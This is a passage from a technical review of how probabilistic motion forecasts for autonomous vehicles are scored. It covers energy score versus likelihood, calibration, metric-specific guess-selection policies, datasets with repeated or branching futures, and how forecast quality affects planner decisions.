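Their results also show that the score depends heavily on how the average distance between samples is calculated. K samples form K(K − 1) ordered pairs of different samples, so the total distance should be divided by K(K − 1). Shahroudi and Kull divided by K², which underestimates the average distance. Zhou and colleagues show that this adds E‖X − X′‖/(2K) to the score, which further penalizes spread. At the junction, a model scored this way would do best by giving the turn a probability of 26% with six samples and 10% with two.

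The error is visible in Shahroudi and Kull's figures. The correct forecast's energy score, multiplied by 100, fell from 16.1 with 50 samples to 15.7 with 300, and the wrong divisor accounts for about two thirds of that fall. The score of a forecast that was too narrow fell from 16.4 to 16.1, so its score with 300 samples matched the correct forecast's with 50. With the right divisor, the expected score is the same for any number of samples above one, and extra samples only reduce the noise. By contrast, the correct forecast's best-of-K final error fell by four fifths between 50 and 300 samples.

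### When two proper scores disagree

All strictly proper scores agree that the true distribution is best. According to *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020), they need not agree on the order of the rest, which in practice means every real model. The formulas above provide an example. Suppose the position of a car along its lane has a standard deviation of 2 metres, and three forecasts have the right centre but different widths:

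| Forecast's standard deviation | Expected NLL | Expected energy score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m (too narrow) | 2.92 | 1.22 m |
| 2 m (correct) | 2.11 | 1.13 m |
| 4 m (too wide) | 2.43 | 1.31 m |

Both forecasts are wrong, but the wide one scores better on NLL and the narrow one scores better on energy score. An evaluator who fears overconfidence has a reason to prefer NLL here, but both scores are proper, so propriety alone is not enough to choose between them.

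The same paper criticises the one-dimensional energy score for favouring outcomes near the median of the forecast, however little probability the forecast gave them. Suppose the model gives the true 70/30 forecast at the junction. If a driver stops at the mean point, which the forecast gave no probability, the penalty is 2.1 metres. If the driver turns, which it gave a 30% chance, the penalty is 4.9 metres. The criticism is fair for single scenes, so individual energy scores are a poor guide to which scenes had outcomes that the forecast gave little probability. Over many scenes, the true forecast still has the lowest average score.

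### Calibration curves

A calibration curve can show what is wrong with a forecast, which a single score does not. For each predicted distribution, the evaluator marks the region that should contain the outcome with a given probability, say 50% or 90%, and counts how often it does. If the model is calibrated, plotting the observed share against the stated probability gives a diagonal line. A curve below the diagonal means the regions are too small or in the wrong place. For manoeuvres, the evaluator can take all the cases where a model gave a turn about a 30% chance and check whether about 30% of those drivers turned.

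*Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (Finet, Da Silva Martins et al., 2025), a survey of pedestrian forecasting, recommends reporting such curves alongside proper scores, because a model's confidence can be wrong even when its point estimates are accurate.

Calibration alone is not enough. Suppose 30% of drivers turn at the junction, and every driver who turns signals first. A model that ignores the signals and gives each car a 30% chance of turning is perfectly calibrated, and so is a model that uses the signals and is always right. The second model is more useful, and it has the better energy score, 0 metres against 2.1. Gneiting and Raftery call the concentration of a forecast its sharpness, and describe the aim of forecasting as the greatest sharpness that calibration allows. A proper score rewards both calibration and sharpness.

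### Recovering a known amount of noise

The simulated test described earlier, in which Zhou and colleagues tried to recover a known amount of noise, also included the closest-run error and two proper scores. The methods that relied on simulation used 500 runs per estimate:

| What the fitting procedure minimised | Median estimate (true value 0.47) | Interquartile range |
|---|---|---|
| Average error of single runs | 0.000 | 0.000 |
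| Error of the closest run | 0.185 | 0.168 |
| Energy score | 0.382 | 0.221 |
| NLL, using the exact likelihood | 0.468 | 0.025 |

The order matches the theory's prediction, but the energy score's estimate is still 19% too low, apparently because each estimate used only one observed trajectory. The median was 0.453 with 2 trajectories, 0.467 with 4, 0.432 with 8 and 0.453 with 12.

The exact likelihood did so well because it made the noise easier to estimate. At every time step, the difference between the car's acceleration and the acceleration given by the formula is one draw of the noise. One trajectory therefore supplies many draws, and the estimate is essentially the average of their squares. The energy score instead reduces the whole trajectory to a single distance. The likelihood method also benefited from the idealised inputs mentioned earlier.

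In a harder version, the researchers estimated six parameters at once from positions with measurement error. The energy score gave the most accurate estimate of the noise in this model. For the model with a random time gap, where the spread parameter also shifts the average path, scoring by the error of the averaged run worked better.

They also explain why an earlier attempt to fit the same kind of model by likelihood failed. It assumed that errors at different moments were independent and equally large, which is untrue for a simulated car because each position depends on the one before. NLL is only as good as the probability formula used to compute it, and designers of neural predictors often make a similar assumption.

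### One distribution, several sets of guesses

Developers have a practical reason to resist scoring the whole distribution, because benchmarks require six trajectories rather than a distribution. One solution is to add a step that selects trajectories from the distribution. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Motion Prediction with Variational Bayesian Mixture*, Lu, Cui and colleagues (2024) trained a model to output a mixture of distributions, one for each possible intention, such as staying on a roundabout or taking the next exit. To enter benchmarks, they ranked candidate endpoints by probability, kept the most probable, deleted its near neighbours and repeated until they had enough.

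Knoche and colleagues turned this step into a general method. For each metric, a separate "policy" works out which guesses should score well, assuming the model's distribution is correct and without using the actual outcome.

Their policy for minFDE is the search described earlier, here fitting six points to 3,000 endpoints drawn from the model. Their policy for soft mAP and miss rate also starts from drawn endpoints, and surrounds each with the window that the benchmark would use if that endpoint were the real one. It picks the endpoint that lies in the most windows, removes those windows, and repeats. Each pick's confidence is the share of windows it covers. At the junction, the policy would first pick "straight" with a confidence of 0.7, then "turn" with 0.3.

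The researchers tested the idea on DONUT, an existing predictor that outputs six modes, each with a probability, a path and a spread around it. They trained it in three ways: by its original winner-takes-all method, and by minimising two versions of NLL. Let p(k, t) be the density that mode k gives to the recorded position at step t. The whole-trajectory version gives each mode one weight, w(k), and minimises:

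−ln Σₖ [w(k) × p(k, 1) × p(k, 2) × … × p(k, T)]

The step-by-step version lets the weights change over time and minimises:

−Σₜ ln Σₖ [w(k, t) × p(k, t)]

These are the results on Waymo's validation data, first with the centres of the six modes as the guesses and then with the policy for each metric:

| Training | minFDE, mode centres | minFDE, policy | Soft mAP, mode centres | Soft mAP, policy |
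|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-takes-all | 1.05 m | 1.08 m | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| NLL, whole trajectory | 1.09 m | 1.04 m | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| NLL, step by step | 1.22 m | 1.02 m | 0.36 | 0.51 |

The step-by-step model has the worst minFDE of the three when scored on its mode centres, but the best when scored with the policy. A developer who looked only at the mode-centre scores would have discarded the most useful distribution. The same reversal occurred among the curves used for the spread around each path. With step-by-step training, a bell curve with an adjustable shape had the worst minFDE from its mode centres, 1.31 metres, and the best after the policy, 1.01 metres.

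Better training improves the results less than the policies do. The winner-takes-all model reaches a soft mAP of 0.48 when the policy chooses its guesses, so the policy accounts for about four fifths of the total rise from 0.34 to 0.51. On minFDE, the fairest comparison is between each model's best results, which are 1.05 metres for the winner-takes-all model and 1.02 metres for the likelihood-trained model. Still, the likelihood-trained model scores better on both metrics, even though it was not trained specifically for either.

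On Waymo's test set, a single set of model weights produced these two entries:

| Policy | Soft mAP (higher is better) | Miss rate | minFDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| For soft mAP and miss rate | 0.50 | 9.0% | 1.33 m |
| For minFDE | 0.16 | 12.0% | 1.03 m |

Each entry beat all the published models in the comparison on the metric its guesses were chosen for, where the previous bests were a soft mAP of 0.48 and a minFDE of 1.05 metres. On the other metric, each was worse than most or all of them. Both entries used the same model of the road users. The minFDE entry's soft mAP was only 0.16 because its guesses were chosen for a different purpose, though such a score would normally suggest a very bad predictor. Part of the drop probably comes from poorly set confidences, which lower soft mAP but don't affect minFDE.

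The method has a stronger justification than the leaderboard. If a model's distribution is correct, the minFDE policy chooses the six points with the lowest expected error against real drivers. No other distribution can lead to a better choice, so a metric combined with its ideal policy is a proper score. It isn't strictly proper, because a wrong distribution can score equally well. At the junction, any forecast that gives both manoeuvres some probability leads to the same two endpoints and a minFDE of zero, whether it gives the turn 30% or 3%. The argument applies less exactly to soft mAP, because its policy is only an approximation.

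The results are also limited to Waymo data, and early trials on Argoverse 2 suggested that the step-by-step model was overfitting. The minFDE policy takes about a quarter of a second per scene, which is too slow for a moving vehicle, but it is meant only for evaluation.

### What QCNet's failure reveals

The policies improved a second existing model, MTR, on every metric. With QCNet, the soft mAP policy helped, but the minFDE policy raised the error from 1.34 to 2.96 metres. Knoche and colleagues attribute this to QCNet aligning the spread of uncertainty around each path with the vehicle's last observed heading. On a bend, the vehicle's heading soon changes, so a long, narrow region of uncertainty would lie across the road instead of along it. QCNet therefore predicts a wider, rounder region, and the minFDE policy spreads its six endpoints across it, covering places where cars rarely go.

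The centres of QCNet's modes were good guesses, and minFDE measures only the centres. But the distribution around them was wrong, so a planner using it would have estimated collision risk from false probabilities. Soft mAP did not reveal the fault because most of the probability still lay near the centres, inside the windows.

Winner-takes-all training caused a milder version of the same problem in DONUT, whose minFDE also got worse under the policy. In one scene, going straight and turning right were much more likely than turning left. The model placed all six modes on the two common manoeuvres and widened them to allow for a left turn, which spread its uncertainty over the wrong areas.

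Failing this test shows that a model's distribution is poor, but a model can also pass with a poor distribution, because the policies use only the predicted endpoints at 3, 5 and 8 seconds. The junction example also shows that even badly wrong probabilities can lead to the right six guesses. NLL and the energy score are stricter tests, and evaluators can apply them without a policy.

### Models that only produce samples

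The first objection to likelihood is that many predictors, including adversarial networks and most other sampling models, output only trajectories, without a probability density. The usual workaround, as Finet and colleagues describe it, is kernel density estimation, in which the evaluator replaces each sample with a small bell-shaped hill and adds the hills up.

The width of the hills affects the result, sometimes more than the model does. Suppose 1% of drivers turn at some junction, and a model with exactly the right probabilities supplies 20 samples. The chance that none of the samples turns is 82%. If none does and the driver turns, ending 10 metres from every sample, the NLL is about 52 with hills 1 metre wide and about 16 with hills 2 metres wide. Neither number is a good measure of the model, whose probabilities were correct.

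Using one fixed smoothing width for all models makes the comparison repeatable but still favours some models over others. For models that don't provide an exact likelihood, the energy score is a better choice because it needs no smoothing. *MoveBench* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting the movements of wild animals, uses the energy score as its main criterion for this reason, and *ESP* uses it to train a generator whose density can't be calculated. Zhou and colleagues also settle on exact likelihood where a model provides it and the energy score where it does not.

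The energy score takes longer to compute because the number of sample pairs grows with the square of the number of samples. For trajectories with 1,200 time steps, Zhou and colleagues measured 0.13 milliseconds with 20 samples and 824 milliseconds with 2,000. Trajectory benchmarks rarely need close to 2,000 samples, so the extra time is a minor obstacle.

### Rare manoeuvres

NLL becomes very large when a model assigns almost no probability to what actually happened. A single scene with an NLL of 52 adds about 0.05 to the average over 1,000 scenes, which can be enough to change which of two good models ranks higher. That change is meaningless if the high NLL comes from a tracking error in the recording.

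The energy score errs in the other direction, by penalising missed rare manoeuvres too lightly. Suppose two endpoints, one for going straight and one for turning, are 10 metres apart. If the true share of drivers who turn is p and a model gives the turn probability q, the model's expected score is 10 × (q − p)² metres worse than that of the true distribution. When 1% of drivers turn, a model that rules out the turn scores only 0.001 metres worse. Under NLL, the same model receives an infinite penalty the first time someone turns. The energy score is strictly proper, so it does penalise the omission, but a one-millimetre difference is too small to detect above the noise in any realistic test.

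For driving, the severity of NLL is easier to defend than this leniency, because a planner may act dangerously if it treats a rare manoeuvre as impossible. A developer can keep the penalty finite by always reserving a little probability for unexpected behaviour, which is sensible forecasting anyway. Developers can catch recording errors by inspecting the scenes with the largest penalties before trusting the average.

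### Correlation over time

A forecast can give the right probabilities for a car's position at each moment and still get its trajectory wrong. Suppose that at each of two successive checkpoints a car is equally likely to be 1 metre ahead of its expected position or 1 metre behind, and that drivers who are ahead at the first are always ahead at the second. A forecast that gives the right probabilities at each checkpoint but treats the two as independent will produce impossible paths half the time, in which the car switches from ahead to behind or from behind to ahead.

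If the evaluator calculates the energy score at each checkpoint and averages the results, both forecasts score 0.5 metres. Of the three variants that Shahroudi and Kull propose, this is the closest to ADE. The step-by-step NLL that worked best for Knoche and colleagues also gives both forecasts the same score. Calculated over both positions together, the energy score is 0.71 for the true forecast and 0.85 for the independent one. This version penalises the fault here, but Zhou and colleagues warn that the energy score is comparatively insensitive to correlation in general.

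They therefore add the variogram score. For every pair of time steps, it compares how much the recorded value changed between them with how much the model expected it to change:

variogram score = Σ w(s, t) × ( |y(s) − y(t)|^½ − E|X(s) − X(t)|^½ )²

Here w(s, t) is a weight that the evaluator chooses for each pair. In the two-checkpoint example, with a weight of 1, the true forecast scores 0 and the independent one scores 0.5. But the variogram score depends only on changes, so shifting every predicted path 5 metres down the road would not affect it. It is therefore useful alongside the energy score but unsafe as a replacement for it. On the recorded drives, the two scores ranked the four fitting methods in the same order.

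### Paths that no car could drive

A good distributional score doesn't guarantee that each sampled path makes sense. Replacing 5% of the samples in the correct forecast for the junction with paths that end off the road, 10 metres from both real endpoints, raises the energy score from 2.10 to 2.12 metres. The expected NLL would rise by 0.05 whether the replacement paths ended on a harmless patch of verge or in a head-on collision, because NLL depends only on the probability assigned to outcomes that really happen.

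Knoche and colleagues set a benchmark record with policies that choose endpoints for 3, 5 and 8 seconds separately and then join them by rank, so the most confident endpoint at 3 seconds is matched with the most confident at 5 and 8. The policies leave the positions in between undefined, and nothing ensures that a car could drive through all three points. That is acceptable for testing a distribution, but a planner would need a different policy.

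Evaluators can answer this objection by checking plausibility directly. Finet and colleagues want them to report collision rates and similar measures alongside proper scores, and to use joint scores for all the road users in a scene. The energy score extends easily to joint predictions because the coordinates of several vehicles can be combined into one long list.

A proper score also cannot make up for a model that is too simple for the behaviour it describes. Zhou and colleagues fitted their car-following model to real drivers using four methods. The energy score gave the best forecasts, but the bands that should have contained 90% of held-back positions contained only 42%. Only the noise could be adjusted at that stage, and changing it could not correct errors in the central path.

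## Whether one observed future is enough to judge a distribution

All the scores so far compare a forecast with what a driver did, and in each recorded scene the driver did only one thing. If a model gives a turn a 30% chance and the car goes straight, the recording can't show whether 30% was right. *The Garden of Forking Paths* (Liang, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) calls this a "fundamental problem" of real trajectory datasets. In its example, a person walks towards a car, so predictions that end near the car are plausible, but an evaluator with one recording would count them as errors if the recorded path ends elsewhere.

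A sceptic could conclude that ordinary recordings cannot test whether a predictor represents driver uncertainty. Zhou and colleagues accept that a single trajectory can favour a wrong distribution by chance, but argue for judging distributions by their average score over repeated observations. Traffic never repeats a scene exactly, so the disagreement is about whether different scenes can stand in for repeats of the same one.

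### What an average over many scenes can show

Let Qₓ be the true distribution in scene x and Pₓ the model's forecast for it. As before, S(P, Q) is the average penalty for forecasting P when outcomes follow Q. Over many scenes with one outcome each, the model's mean score approaches:

average over x of S(Pₓ, Qₓ)

Under a strictly proper score, each scene's expected score is lowest when the predicted distribution matches the true one (Pₓ = Qₓ). The average over scenes is therefore lowest when the model is right in every scene, even if no scene happens twice. If one model beats another over enough scenes, its forecasts were closer to the truth on average, as measured by that score.

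Calibration checks pool scenes in the same way. If a model is right to give each of 1,000 cars a 30% chance of turning, the number that turn will almost always be between 270 and 330. If 400 turn, the model is wrong, although no single car's outcome would be enough to show it.

A good score doesn't show that a model is right, because nobody knows the lowest possible score. A model with an energy score of 2.5 metres could be badly wrong, or it could be as accurate as the variation in drivers' behaviour allows. Li and colleagues tried to estimate such a limit for squared error and final displacement error. They reason that once a model comes close to it, only new types of data can bring much improvement. But their estimate uses the distributions their networks predict, so if those are too wide, the estimated limit will be too high.

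An average can also hide errors that cancel out. In *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, Zgonnikov, Abbink and Markkula (2022) had 16 drivers each make 120 left turns in a simulator across the path of an oncoming car. The car appeared 90, 120 or 150 metres away and was 4, 5 or 6 seconds from arriving, which made nine conditions. Drivers went first in 47% of the 1,878 turns analysed, but only 11 times in roughly 200 in the tightest condition, at 90 metres and 4 seconds. A model that gave every driver a 47% chance of going first would match the overall rate, like the calibrated model that ignored turn signals, but it would predict that drivers went first nearly 100 times in the tightest condition. Without a better model to compare it with, an evaluator would find the fault only by splitting the results by condition.

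Predictions for rare situations are even harder to judge. Suppose one scene in 1,000 is an unusual junction where 30% of drivers turn, and a model predicts a 10% chance of turning. If the turning and non-turning paths end 10 metres apart, the mistake adds 0.4 metres to the energy score at that junction but only 0.4 millimetres to the benchmark average. Scoring the junction separately keeps the other scenes from hiding the error, but 20 visits could easily include anywhere from two to ten turns. Estimating the true share to within 5 percentage points takes about 320 visits, or 320,000 recorded scenes at that frequency.

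The evaluator could get more observations by including similar junctions, but would then have to decide which junctions count as similar. A model may pass when all junctions without traffic lights are grouped together but fail on those with poor visibility. The probability it predicts for one unique scene can therefore be tested only together with its predictions for other scenes that the evaluator groups with it.

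One outcome per driver also can't show whether the variation is between drivers or within each driver. If 47% of drivers go, it might be that 47% always go and the rest never do, or that every driver goes 47% of the time. Only repeated observations of the same drivers can distinguish the two cases. The difference matters when a vehicle has followed the same car long enough to learn its driver's habits.

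### Eleven drivers repeating the same drive

The car-following experiment by Zhou and colleagues provides such repeats. Of the 132 planned runs, 109 are available. The other 23 were not recorded, so the researchers did not choose which runs to leave out. Satellite positioning logged position and speed ten times a second. The lead car did not follow its programme exactly, so each simulation used the lead car's measured path from the corresponding run.

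With several real runs per driver, the researchers could compare the spread of simulated runs with the spread of real ones. These are the results on held-out runs for the four ways of fitting the model's noise:

| What the fitting procedure minimised | Positions inside the 90% band | Simulated spread ÷ real spread | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of single runs | 0.1% | 0.00 | 71.67 |
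| Error of the averaged run | 1.7% | 0.02 | 71.15 |
| Error of the closest run | 34.4% | 0.56 | 60.69 |
| Energy score | 42.1% | 0.74 | 60.11 |

The two best methods differed by only 1% in energy score, but one produced 74% of the real spread and the other 56%. An evaluator who saw only the scores might have treated them as interchangeable.

The spread ratio partly explains why the best bands contained only 42% of positions. If real positions followed a bell curve and the forecast had the right centre but 74% of the right spread, its 90% band would still contain about 78% of them, so most of the shortfall must have another cause. An error in the central path of about 1.4 times the real standard deviation would bring coverage down to 42%. This rough calculation fits the earlier point that adjusting the noise could not correct the central path. Noise wide enough to cover that error would have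 made the forecast too vague and worsened its energy score.

The noise also faded too quickly. For real drivers, the part of acceleration that the formula did not explain had a correlation of 0.57 with its own value 5 seconds later. The correlation was only 0.22 for the model with random acceleration noise and 0.15 for the model with a random time gap. A reference model with longer-lasting disturbances gave 0.64. Drivers who are slow to close a gap tend to stay slow for several seconds, which moves the car further from its expected position than brief disturbances that partly cancel out.

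A long recording is not a substitute for repeated runs. Zhou and colleagues tested an earlier study's shortcut of cutting one trajectory of 1,200 time steps into 100 overlapping blocks and treating the blocks as separate runs. On simulated data where the true value was known, intervals meant to contain it 95% of the time did so only 80% of the time. Intervals based on 12 independent runs contained it 95.6% of the time.

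However, repeated runs by the same people add little information about drivers in general. Three quarters of the residual variance was between drivers, so the 109 runs estimate the average driver's behaviour only about as precisely as single runs by 14 different people would. Drivers also had no choice of manoeuvre, so the experiment cannot test whether a model gives a turn or a merge the right probability.

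### Drivers who faced the same choice many times

In *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023) had nine pairs of people repeatedly drive towards a point where their lanes merged, on course to collide unless someone changed speed. There were 11 starting conditions, with differences of up to 4 metres in projected position and 0.8 metres per second in speed. Each pair drove each condition ten times, making 990 trials, of which 28 ended in a collision.

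When neither driver had an advantage, each went first about half the time. In five other conditions, the same driver went first in every collision-free trial, and in a sixth there was one exception. In the remaining four, one driver went first in a large majority of trials. The right forecast therefore ranged from even odds to near certainty, depending on small differences in position and speed.

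The even split also hid differences between pairs. The researchers' regression estimated the left-hand driver's chance of going first in the neutral condition at 24% for one pair and 54% for another, although these figures are rough because there were only ten trials per pair. Knowing which car merges first also leaves much of the trajectory undetermined. *A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour* (2023) reports that the gap between the cars ranged from 0 to 9 metres for one pair in one condition.

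These frequencies may not hold on a motorway. The drivers watched a top-down view on a screen, controlled only their speed and had no right of way. The researchers told them to keep their initial speed if they could, and the only penalty for a collision was a 20-second wait.

The left-turn experiment was more realistic, with a first-person view and a steering wheel. Each driver met each of the nine conditions about 13 times. Some drivers decided mostly by distance, which had little effect on others. *How Sure is the Driver?* describes a similar experiment where 17 drivers met each of four gaps about 20 times. They pressed a button when they had decided whether to go or wait. In 3.4% of decisions they then did the opposite, usually by waiting after choosing to go. The researchers excluded these trials because they were studying confidence, but a test of a predictor would have to keep them,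 since changes of plan are part of the distribution.

Even 20 repeats give only a rough estimate. If a driver goes half the time, the observed share could easily be off by 20 percentage points.

A theory of how drivers decide could make up for some of the missing repeats. Zgonnikov and colleagues used a drift-diffusion model, in which noisy evidence for going or waiting builds up until it reaches a boundary. In the simplest version, the evidence D changes by:

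dD = v dt + σ dW

Here v is the strength of the evidence for going, dW is random noise and σ is its size. The driver goes if D reaches +a and waits if it reaches −a. Starting from zero, the probability of going is:

1 / [1 + exp(−2va/σ²)]

When va/σ² is 0, the driver goes half the time. At 0.5 the driver goes 73% of the time, and at 2, 98%. The same driver can choose differently when the evidence is balanced, but hardly ever when it is clear. In Zgonnikov and colleagues' version, v depends on the oncoming car's distance and arrival time, and the boundaries move closer together as the car approaches. This version also predicted behaviour in conditions that the researchers had not used to fit it.

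That kind of check is unusual. *Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 publications that apply such models to traffic and found that most did not test them beyond the data used for fitting. Most of the publications that estimated parameters also pooled data across participants, which makes it hard to distinguish inconsistent drivers from consistent drivers who differ from one another.

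### Datasets that create several futures

Liang and colleagues addressed the problem by having people continue the same scene in different ways. They rebuilt seven real scenes in a driving simulator, chose 127 pedestrians and gave each about three plausible destinations. Ten annotators watched the first few seconds and then steered the pedestrians to those destinations. Their dataset, Forking Paths, has 750 futures, an average of 5.9 per pedestrian.

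The researchers drew 20 predictions from each model and measured the distance from every human-made future to the closest prediction. If a model output only one path, they repeated it 20 times. The better version of Social-GAN, which samples many futures, had an average error of 187.1 pixels, only 5% lower than the 197.5 of Social-LSTM, which outputs one path from the same type of input. Sampling more futures helped little when few of them matched the places people might go. Liang and colleagues' own model, Multiverse, reached 168.9, but it also received a labelled map of the image.

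Forking Paths can show whether a model covers several plausible destinations, but not whether its probabilities are right, because the researchers assigned the destinations. If two of six annotators walked to the car, that doesn't mean a third of pedestrians would. The other people and vehicles followed their recorded paths and did not react.

*BranchDrive* (Khanzada, Sridhar and Kwon, 2026) creates several futures for a car by changing its controls. The dataset has 606 simulated situations with 13 futures each, or 7,878 in total. In one future, an expert driving program stays in control. In the other 12, the car accelerates, brakes, steers left or steers right at one of three strengths for 2.5 seconds before the program takes over again. The researchers replayed each route from the start, so the situations match closely but not exactly.

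A model that received only the car's past had an average displacement error of 4.24 metres, compared with 2.20 metres for one that also received the next action. Much of the first model's error therefore came from not knowing the action. But the mix of actions is artificial. Three of the 13 futures involve braking because the researchers chose three braking strengths, so that proportion doesn't measure how often drivers brake. BranchDrive can therefore test whether a model predicts the consequences of braking, but not whether it gives braking the right probability.

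### Diversity and correct uncertainty

A model can appear to represent uncertainty better simply because its predictions vary more. In the tightest left-turn condition, about 5% of drivers went. Suppose that going and waiting put the car 10 metres apart a few seconds later:

| Predicted chance of going | Average distance between samples | Energy score above the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (correct) | 0.95 m | 0 |
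| 20% | 3.2 m | 0.2 m |
| 50% | 5.0 m | 2.0 m |

The 50% forecast is five times as diverse as the correct one and much less accurate. A figure showing one path per manoeuvre would look the same for all three forecasts.

Too much spread within a manoeuvre can make a bad forecast look calibrated. In the bell-curve calculation for the car-following model, the central path was off by 1.4 standard deviations. Making the forecast's spread about 63% larger than the real spread would raise coverage to 90%, but the centre and width would both still be wrong. One run per driver would not reveal these errors because the coverage would be correct, whereas several runs would show that real trajectories were much closer together than the simulated ones.

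Recordings can't easily distinguish a rare manoeuvre from an impossible one, however many there are. If a manoeuvre does not appear in 20 repeats, its probability could still be as high as 14%. An evaluator would need about 300 repeats to have a 95% chance of seeing a manoeuvre that one driver in 100 makes. Checks against the map and the car's physical limits, like the admissibility tests in *CRITERIA*, are better at catching impossible paths, although they don't show how often drivers make the manoeuvres that pass.

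### Data that would settle the dispute

The most useful new dataset would record natural traffic at a fixed set of junctions for long enough to collect several hundred visits of each type, including the rare ones. Researchers would group the visits by the information available to the vehicle at the moment of prediction, and fix the groups before testing any model. Matching will always be imperfect, because the drivers of two cars at the same speed and distance may have different destinations. Stricter matching also leaves fewer visits in each group.

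Most visits should come from different drivers, so that a few people's habits don't dominate. A smaller group of drivers should appear many times, to show how much each one varies. A simulator could provide these repeats if it restored exactly the same starting state, let people choose their own manoeuvres and let the surrounding cars react. Researchers would still need to compare those choices with real traffic, because people may take more risks when a collision only delays them by 20 seconds.

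Researchers could then score the same predictors twice, first against one randomly chosen outcome from each group and then against every outcome in the group. If both scores ranked the predictors in the same order, current benchmarks would be good enough for choosing between models. If the rankings matched at ordinary junctions but not at rare ones, a benchmark with one future per scene would still be useful for most driving, but developers would need repeated observations of rare junctions before trusting a model's probabilities there.

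## Whether better prediction scores lead to safer driving

A prediction affects safety only if it changes what the vehicle does. A forecast can be wrong by several metres without changing the planner's choice, and a small change in one probability can make the vehicle brake. The tests described so far are open-loop, meaning they compare forecasts with recordings. In a closed-loop test, the vehicle acts on the forecasts, usually in a simulator, and the evaluator measures how well it drives. Results differ among studies that compare the two kinds of test, partly because the studies use different planners and simulators.

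### How a planner uses predictions

Many planners generate candidate paths for their own vehicle, estimate a penalty for each and choose the path with the lowest. *From Learned-Mode AV-Traffic Pairing to Planner Decisions* (Wang, 2026) describes a simple planner of this kind. Its candidates combine seven accelerations, from hard braking to speeding up, with three positions in the lane. A collision adds 100 points to the penalty and each 50 metres of progress subtracts 1, so avoiding a collision is worth 5 kilometres of progress. Harsh movements and passing within 4 metres of another road user add smaller penalties. The planner calculates each candidate's penalty in every predicted future, then takes the average, weighted by the probability of each future.

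Other planners use less of the forecast. *Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) tested two established designs. One keeps only the most probable path of each neighbour and relies on frequent replanning to correct mistakes. The other, a contingency planner, prepares separate plans for different predicted manoeuvres but starts them all the same way, so that the vehicle can delay its decision until the neighbour's intention is clearer.

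### An oncoming car that may turn

Suppose an autonomous vehicle is about to drive straight through a junction. An oncoming car will either continue in its own lane or turn across the vehicle's path. 5% of drivers turn, and the two paths are 10 metres apart on average over the prediction horizon. If the vehicle slows down, it incurs a penalty of 2 for delay and discomfort, whatever the other driver does. If it keeps its speed, the penalty is 0 if the car continues and 100 if it turns. These numbers are invented, but Wang's planner also penalises a collision far more than a delay.

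| Forecast given to the planner | What the planner expects | Choice | True expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged path | A car about 0.5 m from the "continue" path | Keep speed | 5 |
| Most probable path | A car that continues | Keep speed | 5 |
| Both paths, with probabilities | A 5% chance of a collision | Slow down | 2 |

Slowing down is the better choice whenever the chance of a turn is above 2%, which is the penalty for slowing divided by the penalty for a collision. Neither single path shows the chance of a turn. If half of all drivers turned, the averaged path would run midway between the two real ones, and the planner might steer to avoid a place the car would not go.

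If a model stops predicting the turn, its most probable path doesn't change, so an ADE calculated from that path stays the same. The probability-weighted ADE at this junction improves from 0.95 to 0.5 metres. If one scene in 100 is like this, the benchmark average improves by 4.5 millimetres, even though the planner now chooses the dangerous action instead of the safe one.

A contingency planner could do better than either action in the table. Suppose it eases off for a second and then brakes only if the car starts to turn. If this plan has a cost of 0.5 when the car continues and 2.5 when it turns, the expected cost is 0.6. The planner can prepare this plan only if the forecast includes the turn.

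A planner that uses only the most probable path would slow down for another car's possible turn only if the model gave that turn a probability above 50%. It would therefore drive more safely with a false forecast of 60% than with the correct 5%, and a closed-loop test with this planner would rank the false forecast higher. So when closed-loop and open-loop rankings disagree, the closed-loop ranking is not always the better measure of prediction quality.

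### Braking for futures that are too unlikely

Too much spread has the opposite effect. Suppose the oncoming car is on a road with no junction, and its centre is 3.5 metres to the side of the vehicle's. Both are 2 metres wide, so they collide if the car drifts at least 1.5 metres towards the vehicle. If the car's sideways position follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.4 metres, the chance of a collision is about 0.01%. A model that doubles the standard deviation to 0.8 metres raises the estimated chance to 3%. That is above the 2% threshold, so the vehicle slows down for every oncoming car.

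Both forecasts have the same centre, so the error of the central path does not reveal the fault. Best-of-K error might even favour the wider forecast. *Pedestrian motion prediction evaluation for urban autonomous driving* (2024) makes a similar objection to scoring many candidate trajectories. Even if a pedestrian is walking along the pavement, the vehicle may have to react to one unlikely candidate that has them crossing the road.

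A planner could ignore every predicted future below a certain probability, but a cut-off of 5% or more would also remove the real risk at the junction. Probabilities need to be most accurate near the threshold where the planner's decision changes. For example, predicting a 20% chance of a turn instead of 5% would not change the planner's action, but predicting 1% would.

### Choosing predictors by scenario

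Da and colleagues propose giving spread more weight in dangerous scenes and accuracy more weight in simple ones. Their score for a forecast is:

score = c × spread − (1 − c) × ADE

Here c is the probability that the scene is critical, which a neural network estimates from the recent movements of the vehicle and its neighbours. Spread measures the area over which the predicted positions are scattered.

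They tested three predictors, MTR, AutoBot and Wayformer, with one planner in 9,059 nuScenes scenes. They rated the driving on collisions, smoothness and efficiency, then calculated how closely each prediction score followed the overall rating. A positive correlation means that a higher score went with better driving:

| Prediction score | MTR | AutoBot | Wayformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADE, with its sign reversed | −0.34 | −0.37 | −0.40 |
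| Spread alone | −0.59 | +0.61 | −0.59 |
| Combined score | +0.22 | +0.27 | +0.18 |

More accurate predictions were associated with worse driving, but each column covers one predictor, so the correlations compare scenes rather than predictors. A slow queue is easy to predict and also slow to drive through, which could produce a negative correlation even if better predictions always helped. The detailed results fit this explanation, since scenes with a low ADE tended to have less efficient driving, with a correlation of about −0.3 for each predictor, but ADE had almost no relationship with collisions.

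Only the combined score correlated positively with driving performance for all three predictors, and it accounts for at most 7% of the variation in that performance. Like the diversity measures, it rewards unrealistic spread, which in a critical scene could make the vehicle brake for manoeuvres that drivers hardly ever make. The formula also adds an area to a distance, so the balance between them would change if the evaluator measured in feet instead of metres.

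Removing the neural network made the correlations inconsistent across predictors, which is some evidence that the type of scene matters. The results therefore support scoring critical and simple scenes separately more than they support this formula. They do not show that choosing a predictor by its combined score makes a vehicle safer.

### When all the scores improve together

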